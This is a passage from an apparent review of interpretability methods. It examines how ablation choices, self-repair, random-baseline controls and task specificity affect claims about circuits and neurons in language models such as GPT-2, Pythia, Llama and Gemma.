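- whether the units are layers, heads, neurons or something smaller
- whether the experimenter ablates whole units, single edges or complete paths from input to output
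- which value replaces the original
- whether the ablation covers every token position or only those the circuit specifies
- whether the test destroys information in a clean run or restores it in a corrupted one
- whether it alters the circuit or everything outside it

Seven earlier studies had used seven different combinations. Miller and colleagues then took published circuits and changed only the test.

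Wang and colleagues got their score of 87% by mean-ablating whole heads at specific token positions. Scores were much higher when Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead. The median was well above 100% when they ablated edges at specific positions, although this test most closely matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. Scores fell when Miller and colleagues used resampled values instead of means, or ablated every position. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%, which means that the circuit made the wrong name more likely than the right one.

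The score even depended on whether averaging came before or after division. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3.2 and 0.4. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 88%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 80% and 400%, gives 240%. Averaging percentages also gave substantially higher scores on the real prompts, and the circuit scored tens of thousands of percent on a few of them.

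Resampling can also push a model towards a wrong answer. In one task, Pythia 2.8B has to name which of three sports a famous athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model gave an accuracy of about a third, the same as guessing. Resampling the whole model gave an accuracy of 0%, because the replacement activations always came from prompts about athletes in a different sport.

The methods disagree partly because they test different claims. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so the correct circuit should be clear. The program calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The edge has to be in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but it can be left out under resampling, which replaces the information with an identical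 copy.

Earlier researchers compared the results of three search algorithms that relied on resampling with the zero-ablation circuit, and all three sets of results appeared to contain mistakes. When Miller and colleagues ran all three algorithms on edges and compared the results with the resampling circuit instead, each algorithm recovered that circuit perfectly. By the same logic, a circuit for indirect object identification should include whatever makes GPT-2 small output a name at all if the test uses zero ablation, but not if it uses mean ablation over similar sentences.

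Newer models are also sensitive to the ablation method. The preprint *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested its circuits with resampled values and then with means. On a task of completing Python documentation, circuits in Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.00 with means, while one in Llama 3.2 1B still scored 0.92. Circuits seemed to be more sensitive when more edges were ablated.

The ablation method can also change comparisons between circuits. With resampling, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that a circuit did slightly better on prompts whose words were about as common as those in the prompts used to find it (p ≤ 0.028 in every model). The advantage wasn't significant in any model with mean ablation, and it disappeared with zero ablation. They concluded that it came from the resampled activations and not from real specialisation.

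One response is to make a narrower claim. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) keeps a set of heads fixed and measures their effect under removal and under patching in two directions. It reports how much the effect depends on the method, without assuming that a single circuit is right for every method.

### Self-repair

Even with a well-chosen replacement value, later units can make up for part of what an ablation removes. This effect, called self-repair, can make an important unit look unimportant.

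McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind and 1,209 prompts about facts. They recorded how much each layer's output added directly to the logit of the model's preferred token, then resample-ablated the layer and recorded how far the logit fell. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the layer's direct contribution, although one would expect it to fall by at least that much because later layers also use the layer's output.

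When a unit in the middle layers was switched off, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from an attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the preferred token but now lowered it less. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

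Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurement to single heads, ordinary text and several model families. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

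Possibly 30% of the repair involves no backup unit. Removing a head usually shrinks the divisor that rescales the residual stream, which scales up everything left in the stream, including support for the right answer. Among the tokens where one Pythia-160M head contributed most, the divisor shrank on 91% with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in the same model could even raise the right token's logit when the head had been supporting that token. The replacement value therefore affects how much self-repair an experimenter measures.

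Ahmad and colleagues argue that much apparent repair occurs because later units were already counteracting the unit that was removed. Suppose one unit adds 1.0 to the right answer's logit and a later unit subtracts 0.4 in response. Removing the first unit takes away the 1.0 but also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.6, even though no other unit has replaced the first one's contribution.

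Ahmad and colleagues tested whether later units switch on as backups after damage or counteract the key neurons all the time. They intervened on one or two key neurons at different doses in each of four models that were judging whether statements were true, and measured how the contributions of later units changed. A backup should show no change until the dose reaches some threshold, while a unit that always counteracts the key neurons should change in proportion to the dose. Of 81 later units, 68 changed reliably with the dose, 52 of them in the opposing direction. Straight lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91), though they accept that another smooth curve might also fit.

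Layers also counteract one another in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous one wrote, and that the strength of the correction depends on the previous layer's output. Removing a layer would therefore also remove much of the correction to it. But this can't account for all self-repair, because GPT-2, which has the best-known backup heads, doesn't show the pattern.

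Real backups probably exist alongside this opposition. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) zero-ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL that retrieve information from earlier in the text, and measured 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.51 came from components other than the heads known to suppress copied tokens. With twenty or more heads removed, these other components contributed at least twice as much as weakened suppression.

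### Removing units singly and together

If either of two heads can produce a behaviour without the other, each looks irrelevant when removed alone, but removing both destroys the behaviour. Conversely, if one head raises the right answer's logit by 2 and another lowers it by 2, removing either one has a large effect, but removing both leaves the logit unchanged.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the first pattern in GPT-2 small in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name mover heads reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them together with the eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

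Gong and colleagues also prove that testing units singly can't solve this problem in general. A backup that is completely dormant in the intact model can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a unit that does nothing, so no score based on those three measures can distinguish them. Testing every combination isn't practical either, since GPT-2 small has 487,344 possible sets of three heads. They instead start with a set of heads already known to matter, measure the effect of every remaining head with and without that set in place, and rank the remaining heads by how much their effect grows when the set is removed.

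Gong and colleagues scored the rankings by the chance that a known backup head ranks above another head, so guessing would score 0.5. Their method scored 0.941, compared with 0.603 for removing heads one at a time and 0.665 for the best attribution score. As a control, they replaced the name movers with sets of three other heads, matched for depth and for how much their removal changed the model's output and harmed task performance. The score fell to 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. When they removed the name movers and held the backups at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

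However, these backups already contributed a total of 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model. Their contribution grew as Gong and colleagues removed more of the name movers, reaching 1.68 once the name movers were gone. Ahmad and colleagues' account also predicts this gradual growth. In their test on this circuit, seven of the ten heads they could reach followed a straight line, and all seven contributed more as the name movers' signal weakened. The two groups disagree about whether to call this a backup, but on either view, removing only the name movers understates their contribution.

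### When the methods agree

Some conclusions hold whichever method is used. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that, when shown sums whose answers are all one too high, continues the pattern. The paper ablated the heads it held responsible for this, using either zeros, average values from ordinary addition, or values specific to each prompt. With all three methods, off-by-one answers fell to 0% and ordinary correct answers rose to 100%. This is more convincing than a similar fall in performance under all three would be, because a network disrupted by strange values would be unlikely to start getting every sum right.

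Such agreement makes it unlikely that the effect came from one particular replacement value, but it doesn't rule out errors that the methods share. If a hook is in the wrong place, as in the program that Huang audited, every replacement value goes to the wrong place. Backup heads can compensate for the loss of an important unit, making it look unimportant under all of these methods. Switching off a unit that every task needs will also do damage under all of them.

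Disagreement between ablation methods can also be informative. If zero ablation greatly reduces performance and mean ablation barely changes it, the unit may supply something that every prompt in the task needs, or setting it to zero may have disrupted later layers. Either way, the drop under zero ablation does not show that the unit carries the information that distinguishes one prompt from another.

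## Which published circuits and neuron sets beat random ones of the same size?

When Wang and colleagues published their circuit for indirect object identification in 2022, they didn't compare it with random circuits of the same size. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, made that comparison and added several stricter tests. They treated each circuit as a set of edges and tested six:

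- the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small
- a greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small, which continues "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year
- an induction circuit in a two-layer transformer, which copies the way a word continued earlier in the text
- a docstring circuit in a four-layer transformer, which predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function
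- two circuits in tiny transformers that a program called Tracr compiled from known code, one for reversing a sequence and one for calculating what share of the tokens are "x"

### Three strict tests and two looser ones

The null hypothesis in the strict tests is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes unless there is enough evidence to reject that hypothesis. In the looser tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is unremarkable, and a circuit passes only if there is enough evidence to reject it.

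| Test | Null hypothesis | Outcome that counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40% to 60% of examples | No rejection |
| Independence | After the circuit's removal, the remaining model's scores are unrelated to the full model's scores | No rejection |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge does, over 90% of the time | No rejection for any edge |
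| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | Rejection |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | Rejection |

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model, because an exact substitute should do slightly better on about half the examples and slightly worse on the rest. This standard is harsh, since a circuit that recovered 95% of the model's score on every example would never outscore the model and so would fail.

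The independence test removes the circuit and examines the rest of the model. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, the remaining model's scores should be unrelated to the full model's scores on the same examples. Shi and colleagues measured how strongly the two sets of scores were related, then repeatedly shuffled one set to see how strong a relation chance would produce.

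The minimality test compares a circuit's edges with irrelevant ones, but nobody knows in advance which edges are irrelevant. Shi and colleagues therefore added a random path to the circuit, assumed the path did nothing, and measured the effect of removing one of its edges. They repeated this 10,000 times for the GPT-2 circuits and 1,000 times for the others.

The sufficiency test compares the circuit with 100 random circuits, each built by adding the edges along random paths from the model's input to its output until it was large enough. At the usual 5% significance level, a circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100 to pass. Larger random circuits make the test harder, because a random circuit with most of the model's edges probably contains most of the real circuit.

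| Test | Two compiled circuits | Induction | Indirect object | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Sufficiency, against random circuits with this share of the model's edges | – | Pass at 30% | Pass at 90% | Pass at 90% | Pass at 30% |
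| Partial necessity, against random circuits from the rest of the model | – | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Partial necessity, against random circuits from the whole model | – | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Only the compiled circuits passed all three strict tests. They passed the equivalence test only as a formality, because a compiled circuit scores exactly the same as its model and the test can't handle ties. None of the discovered circuits came close to equivalence. The indirect object circuit outscored the model on 24% of examples, the docstring circuit on 10%, the greater-than circuit on 7% and the induction circuit on 3%.

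The induction circuit passed the independence test (p = 0.669), but this means only that the test found no relation between the scores in a sample of just 40 stretches of text. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often this test, or the equivalence test, would miss a real departure from the ideal.

About half of the greater-than circuit's edges, and about 20% of the indirect object circuit's, could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. The docstring circuit is listed as minimal in the paper's main results, but the appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges differed significantly from irrelevant edges.

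Discovered circuits did better on the looser tests, but the partial necessity results were odd. On the indirect object and greater-than tasks, replacing only the circuit's activations with values from a corrupted prompt did more damage than replacing the whole model's. This may be because damage is measured as distance from the full model's score. A fully corrupted model should score the two names about equally, while a partly corrupted one can score the wrong name higher and so end up further away. The pattern disappeared with zero ablation, and Shi and colleagues concluded that a circuit can't be judged only by the damage from removing it.

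In 2024, Shi and colleagues tested discovered circuits in GPT-2 small and toy models and concluded that they fall short of the ideal but are far from random. They fixed the number of edges in their random circuits but didn't match those circuits to the real one on layer, type of unit or activity. Later studies have tested larger models, sometimes with more closely matched controls.

### Attention heads in three larger models

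*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compared selected heads with random ones in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. All three models use about 1 billion parameters on each token, though OLMoE has 7 billion in total. The four tasks were indirect object identification, greater-than, successor sequences (continuing a list of days, months or numbers) and variable binding (recalling which city a named person lives in).

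Xu selected heads by where they attend. A candidate name mover, for example, attends more to the indirect object than to the subject. Xu then replaced the outputs of the top five heads with their averages and recorded the change in accuracy. As a control, Xu did the same with ten random sets of five heads from the same layers, excluding the selected heads. The last column of the table shows the extra drop in accuracy from replacing the selected heads, divided by the standard deviation of the accuracy changes across the random sets.

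| Heads removed | Model | Change in accuracy (points) | Change for random heads (mean ± SD) | Extra damage in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Pythia | −69 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | – |
| S-inhibition | Pythia | −33 | −4.4 ± 7.3 | 3.9 |
| Name movers | OLMoE | −18 | −0.5 ± 5.1 | 3.4 |
| S-inhibition | OLMo | −32 | −6.6 ± 9.3 | 2.7 |
| Successor | OLMo | −81 | −57.5 ± 18.1 | 1.3 |
| Name movers | OLMo | −17 | −9.6 ± 8.8 | 0.8 |
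| Successor | Pythia | −38 | −21.0 ± 29.5 | 0.6 |
| Name movers | Pythia | +7 | +2.7 ± 4.0 | −1.1 |

The greater-than heads in Pythia beat random heads most clearly. Ablating random heads lowers accuracy by 0.0 points, but this doesn't prove that they do nothing. Pythia gets 99.6% of these prompts right, so ablating random heads could narrow the right answer's margin without changing the model's top answer. The 69-point loss from ablating the greater-than heads is far too large for this to explain.

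The name movers in OLMoE also did much better than random heads. Xu reports this as 34 times the random average, but that ratio is unreliable because the random average is close to zero. With ten draws and a standard deviation of 5.1, the true average could easily be −2, which would reduce the ratio to 9. The difference measured in standard deviations is more stable. Neither measure makes up for the small number of draws, because the lowest possible p-value with ten random sets is 1/11, or 0.09.

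Removing the successor heads in OLMo lowered performance by 81 points, the largest drop in the table, but removing random heads from the same layer lowered it by 57.5 points on average. All five successor heads are in the first layer. Xu argues that removing any five heads from that layer is destructive because the rest of the model depends on the token embeddings they process.

Small samples from one layer also vary a lot. OLMo has 16 heads in its first layer, so each random set takes five of the 11 that remain. If two of those 11 were indispensable, about 73% of random sets would include at least one and do great damage, while the rest would do little. Xu therefore advises against treating random heads from the first layer as a precise baseline.

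The problem also occurs in later layers. Pythia's successor heads are in layers 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8 (counting from 0), and random sets from those layers had effects ranging from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 73. The most damaging random set did nearly twice as much damage as the selected heads, so these layers must contain heads that matter more for the task than the ones Xu selected.

In Pythia, removing the name movers improved accuracy by 7 points. Xu concludes that earlier heads compute the answer and that the name movers only attend to it. This may be too strong, because removing the S-inhibition heads alone lowered accuracy by 33 points, while removing them together with the name movers lowered it by 53 and made the model score the wrong name higher on average. The name movers may therefore help produce the correct name once the S-inhibition heads are gone, as backup heads do in GPT-2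 small.

Comparison with random heads can also show that a selected set hurts performance on the task. On variable binding, removing the five heads that attended most to the relevant city raised Pythia's accuracy from 49% to 86%, while removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 7.6 points. Four of the five attended mainly to the first token of the prompt, as over half of Pythia's heads do. Xu suggests that these heads add a signal that competes with the right answer.

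Xu's controls match the selected heads on layer and number but not on activity. The ten-draw results also leave out variable binding and the previous token heads, which had some of the largest effects, including a loss of 82 points on indirect object identification in Pythia. Caution is also warranted because GPT-2 small preferred the indirect object on only 57% of Xu's prompts, compared with 99.3% in Wang and colleagues' test. A gap that large suggests that the prompts or the scoring differ, though Xu concludes that the model can't do the task.

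### Living and non-living agents

The prompt "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a person, such as an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for a thing, such as a storm. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) searched four models for the edges behind this distinction. They scored each prompt by the average logit of 400 to 450 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of nouns for things.

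Edges in each model were ranked by attribution score on 500 pairs of prompts, and the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85% was kept. This circuit contained 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and 7% to 13% in the other models. It was more faithful than an equal number of random edges by 87.6 percentage points in GPT-2 small, 93.5 in Llama 3.2 3B, 87.9 in Gemma 3 4B and 85.6 in Qwen.

These gaps are large, but the random edges were easy to beat. The circuits' faithfulness was between 86% and 92%, so the random edges must have scored about zero. Punzo and colleagues matched them to each circuit only by number, not by layer or activity.

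A second control was harder to beat. Punzo and colleagues removed the 20 highest-ranked edges from the full model, then restored them and removed other sets of 20 from the edges ranked 21 to 200. They tested nine sets of consecutive ranks and 100 random sets.

| Faithfulness after removing 20 edges | Top 20 | Most damaging neighbouring ranks | Most damaging random set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.712 | 0.758 |
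| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.741 | 0.760 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.696 | 0.764 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.583 | 0.749 |

No other set came close to the top 20 in any model. This comparison is much better evidence than the one with random edges because all the alternatives also ranked highly, but it doesn't match the sets for activity either.

It is less clear that the top edges are specific to animacy. One of the highest-ranked edges runs from the input to the first MLP block. The two prompts in a pair differ only in their verb, and removing an edge means giving it the value from the other prompt. Doing this so close to the input is much like changing the verb, so any task that depended on the verb might need the same edge. Punzo and colleagues similarly found that the first MLP block contributes little directly to the choice between people and things, and seems to prepare information for later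 blocks.

Punzo and colleagues also searched for and tested their circuits using only the prompts on which the model made the right distinction, just under half of the total. When they changed both the sentences and the nouns, the circuits' accuracy fell to between 5% and 52%, although the full models still scored 84% to 94%. They describe the result as a robust circuit for this behaviour but not the only circuit for animacy.

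### A few hundred neurons for grammatical agreement

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for much smaller units. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has".

They ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. They then kept the highest-ranked neurons, set all the others to their average values, and tested the model on 40 new pairs. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb. With about 200, faithfulness was nearly perfect, and removing those neurons did almost as much damage as removing every MLP neuron. (The count treats one neuron at two token positions as two.)

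Many researchers had thought that circuits of single neurons would be too large to be useful, and had turned to sparse autoencoder features instead. Arora and colleagues found that much of the difference in size between the two kinds of circuit arose because earlier comparisons used the outputs of the MLP block, which mix its neurons together. Circuits made from the neurons themselves were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from those outputs. The rest of the difference disappeared when they used RelP, an attribution method related to layer-wise relevance propagation that needs only one backward pass.

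The study's main comparisons are with autoencoder features and other parts of the network, not with random or equally active neurons. The lack of a random control matters little, because 200 random neurons out of 459,000 would almost certainly restore nothing. A control using equally active neurons would be more informative, but two aspects of the study reduce the risk that activity explains the result.

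A neuron gets an attribution score of zero if it is equally active on the singular and plural sentences, however active it is. Ablation then sets neurons to their average, which preserves their usual activity. Some risk remains, because a very active neuron can show a large difference for the same reason as the loud unit in the earlier example. The risk is greater in a second version of the experiment, which had no paired sentences and multiplied the gradient by the whole activation instead of the difference in activation between two sentences.

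The result is good evidence that a small set of neurons can carry the grammatical number information that the verb depends on. It doesn't show that those neurons are used only for agreement, because Arora and colleagues measured the damage from removing them only on agreement.

### Hallucination neurons

Gao and colleagues reported that a tiny share of a language model's neurons, which they called H-neurons, can be used to both detect and influence hallucination, where the model makes false statements. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and its medical relative, MedGemma 4B.

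Cavus and colleagues asked each model every question ten times and kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups from the activity of 348,160 neurons. The classifier had an L1 penalty, which pushes most neurons' weights to exactly zero, and they counted every neuron with a non-zero weight as a hallucination neuron. This left between two and ten neurons, depending on the model and the questions.

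The neurons detected wrong answers well on some sets of questions. In Gemma, they had an AUROC of 0.974 on biomedical questions, 0.811 on trivia and 0.628 on general web questions. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

The evidence that the neurons influence the answers is much weaker. Cavus and colleagues set them to zero and compared the effect with that of removing an equal number of random neurons from the same layers.

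| Accuracy | Intact model | Without hallucination neurons | Without random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma, biomedical questions | 48.6% | 47.7% | 50.4% |

The paper reports that removing hallucination neurons has a significant effect that removing random neurons doesn't reproduce, but its significance test compared the hallucination neurons with the intact model, not with the random neurons. On trivia, removing the hallucination neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, and removing random neurons lowered it by 1.4. On the biomedical questions, removing the hallucination neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while removing random neurons raised it by 1.8. If random sets can change accuracy this much, a 0.9-point loss isn't remarkable.

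Removing these neurons made the model less accurate, when it should have become more accurate if they caused hallucination. One possible reason is that the classifier can also select neurons that are more active when the answer is right.

Cavus and colleagues then tested whether these neurons were the only ones the classifier could have selected. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, an L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the others more or less arbitrarily. In Gemma, 19 of the 22 selected neurons correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had left out. Under a different penalty, which spreads weight across similar neurons, at most a quarter of the originally selected neurons ranked among the top ones.

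Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons detect hallucination and have a small causal effect, but that the method doesn't locate a unique site for it. The first part is well supported. The second needs stronger controls, because the random neurons matched the selected ones only in layer and number. Cavus and colleagues propose a control using neurons highly correlated with the selected ones, which would also match their activity more closely, but they haven't yet tried it.

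### Models with a known circuit

Researchers can check a proposed circuit against the correct one in a compiled model, but not in a trained language model. They know which units of the compiled model carry out each step because they wrote the program that Tracr converted into its weights.

Shi and colleagues used compiled models to check that their strict tests wouldn't reject a correct circuit. But compiled models have no spare heads or overlapping functions, so a test or search method that works on them may still fail on a trained model. Miller and colleagues found that even a compiled model's correct circuit can depend on the ablation method.

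InterpBench, released in 2024, is a collection of small transformers that were trained, rather than compiled, to follow chosen circuits. The models are trained so that swapping activations inside the circuit changes the output as the intended program predicts, and units outside the circuit have no effect. Their weights are more like those of an ordinary model than compiled weights are, and researchers still know which edges a search should find.

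Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, MIB, includes an InterpBench model alongside ordinary language models. MIB has no list of correct edges for the ordinary models, so it measures how faithful a method's circuits are at different sizes. One of its scores is the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1, so a perfect score is 0. Mueller and colleagues found that methods based on attribution and methods that learn which edges to keep performed best.

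Arora and colleagues compared their own method with MIB's published scores for Llama 3.1. These are averages over five tasks, including indirect object identification, arithmetic and multiple-choice science questions:

| Method | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching, with values from a contrasting prompt | 0.08 |
| RelP | 0.08 |
| Edge attribution patching, with mean values | 0.15 |
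| Attribution patching of whole units, with integrated gradients | 0.41 |
| Attribution patching of whole units | 0.45 |
| Information flow routes | 0.59 |
| Random | 0.74 |

Scoring edges worked far better than scoring whole units, probably because a unit can send useful information to one later unit and irrelevant information to another. Information flow routes, the worst method apart from random selection, scores an edge by how much it adds to the residual stream rather than by its effect on the answer, so it resembles ranking units by activity. On indirect object identification, it did even worse than random edges, scoring 0.83 against 0.74 (lower is better).

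Every attribution method in the table beat random selection by a wide margin, though by less on harder tasks. Edge attribution patching with contrasting prompts scored 0.01 on indirect object identification and 0.18 on the harder set of science questions (lower is better). Most of the circuits researchers have studied closely come from simple tasks with fixed sentence patterns, where these methods do best.

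## Does a circuit serve only the task it was found for?

A circuit can beat random components on its own task because every task depends on it. For instance, an MLP block that does early processing for every prompt will beat random components on any task. Huang's five copying heads in GPT-2 small may be an example, since they beat random heads on copying but failed the comparison with arithmetic.

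To check whether a circuit serves only the task it was found for, a researcher has to remove the circuits of other tasks too. In this invented example, the researcher has found an addition circuit and a capitals circuit in each of two networks. The numbers are drops in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Units removed | Addition, network 1 | Capitals, network 1 | Addition, network 2 | Capitals, network 2 |
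|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition circuit | 62 | 58 | 62 | 9 |
| Capitals circuit | 60 | 64 | 11 | 64 |
| Random units, equal in number | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 |

In both networks, each circuit does over 50 points more damage to its own task than random units do, so all four circuits would look successful if the random control were the only one. The specificity gap is much smaller in network 1 than in network 2. For addition, it is 62 − 60 = 2 points in network 1 and 62 − 11 = 51 points in network 2. For capitals, it is 64 − 58 = 6 points in network 1 and 64 − 9 = 55 points in network 2.

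The gap compares different circuits on the same task, so it doesn't matter if one task is easier to disrupt than another. But circuit size affects the gap, because removing a larger circuit usually does more damage to every task. And if removing any of the circuits reduces addition accuracy to zero, the gap for addition is zero, no matter how much more the model relied on the addition circuit than on the others.

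### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani measured the gap for six tasks:

- adding two-digit numbers
- evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)"
- indirect object identification
- CopyColors, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object described in the prompt
- ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, two sets of multiple-choice science questions

They used five models of up to 4 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B. For each task, they scored every unit on each of 1,000 examples. They did this with two methods, RelP and EAP-IG. EAP-IG is a version of edge attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted prompt and the normal one.

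Li and Subramani took the top 10% of units on each example as that example's circuit, and the units that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits as the task's circuit. They did this twice, once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks (which they call components) as the units and once with single MLP neurons. They then set each circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

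Besides the specificity gap, they calculated two other measures. The first is how consistently a task uses the same units:

reuse = average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit

If each example's circuit has 20 components and 18 of them are in the task's circuit, reuse is 90%.

The second measure is necessity, which compares the circuit with what they call a capacity-conserved control. This is a random set from outside the circuit, with the same number of heads and the same number of MLP blocks. The formula is:

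necessity = (accuracy without the control − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

If a model scores 80% intact, 64% without the control and 16% without the circuit, necessity is (64 − 16) / 80 = 0.6.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
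| Average specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| The same gap with mean ablation | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

The same heads and MLP blocks appeared in component circuits from example to example, but these circuits were hardly specific to their task. Removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits were much more specific, since removing a task's own circuit hurt performance far more than removing another task's. However, a neuron circuit covered only about 4% of the neurons that mattered on a typical example.

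The contrast was just as clear when Li and Subramani replaced activations with their averages instead of setting units to zero. For components, the accuracy drops under the two kinds of ablation had a correlation of 0.97.

A component circuit's contents depended more on the scoring method than on the task. For a single task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits had a Jaccard overlap of 0.23. Circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 when EAP-IG found both, and about 0.38 when RelP did. If a circuit described how a model performs one particular task, circuits found for the same task by different methods should overlap more than circuits found for different tasks by the same method.

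### When a circuit contains most of the MLP blocks

The component result arises partly because there are so few MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP block, which makes 234 components. A circuit with 10% of them has about 24 components, and nearly all of these were MLP blocks in the circuits found by EAP-IG. The addition circuit contained about 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks.

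Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must have at least 22 in common, so high overlap between tasks was unavoidable. A small specificity gap was also likely, because a model without 24 of its 26 MLP blocks is unlikely to do any task. The circuits for logic and for indirect object identification were identical in one of the Gemma models, so no ablation could have distinguished them.

The capacity-conserved control also fails here. It should contain as many MLP blocks as the circuit, but the circuit leaves only two to choose from. The Llama and Qwen circuits had more heads, but Li and Subramani's counts imply that every EAP-IG circuit contained more than half of its model's MLP blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, the addition circuit contained all 28. A matched control was impossible, so whatever the researchers removed instead had fewer MLP blocks than the circuit. This probably made the circuits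 look more necessary than they are.

In the two Gemma models, RelP chose at most about half of the MLP blocks, so a matched control was possible. Necessity was only 0.11 and 0.08, but these models also had the largest specificity gaps for components, at 13.1 and 13.7 points. In the other three models, where most RelP circuits contained over half of the MLP blocks, the gaps were between −1.0 and 1.1 points. This suggests that component circuits can be somewhat specific if they leave enough of the network intact, though two versions of one model are weak evidence. Circuits with only the top 1% of components (3 to 12 of them) support this for one task, addition, where the circuit was specific in most models.

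Li and Subramani also asked whether specialised components were hidden among the shared ones. They kept only components that appeared in every example's circuit, then divided each pair of circuits into a shared core and the components exclusive to one task. Removing the shared core did the most damage to every task except addition. Removing the components exclusive to one task generally hurt other tasks at least as much as that task. Addition was again the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy when its exclusive components were removed, while the other tasks lost 25% of theirs.

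In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks, whose function Li and Subramani didn't investigate. They examined the three attention heads by recording what each attended to at the end of 16 prompts per task:

- One head put 76% of its attention on the marker that begins the text, which many heads do when they have nothing useful to attend to.
- Another put 74% of its attention on the body of the prompt, and much of it on the words that mattered most: the digits in addition, the true and false values in logic, and the names in indirect object identification.
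- The third divided its attention between the opening marker and the prompt, and favoured the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

The second head seems to find the relevant items in each of several tasks. Attention patterns alone can't confirm this, because they don't show what the head does with those items.

### Neurons and features

The neuron circuits have a different weakness, because they vary widely in size. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for ARC Challenge had about 170 neurons and the one for CopyColors had about 6,900. CopyColors and the two ARC tasks lost between 55% and 72% of their accuracy when their own circuit was removed, and at most 31% when another task's circuit was removed. For CopyColors, size might explain part of the difference, since the other circuits averaged only about 1,200 neurons. For ARC Challenge, size should have had the opposite effect, because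 the other circuits were about 15 times larger than its own, yet removing them did less damage.

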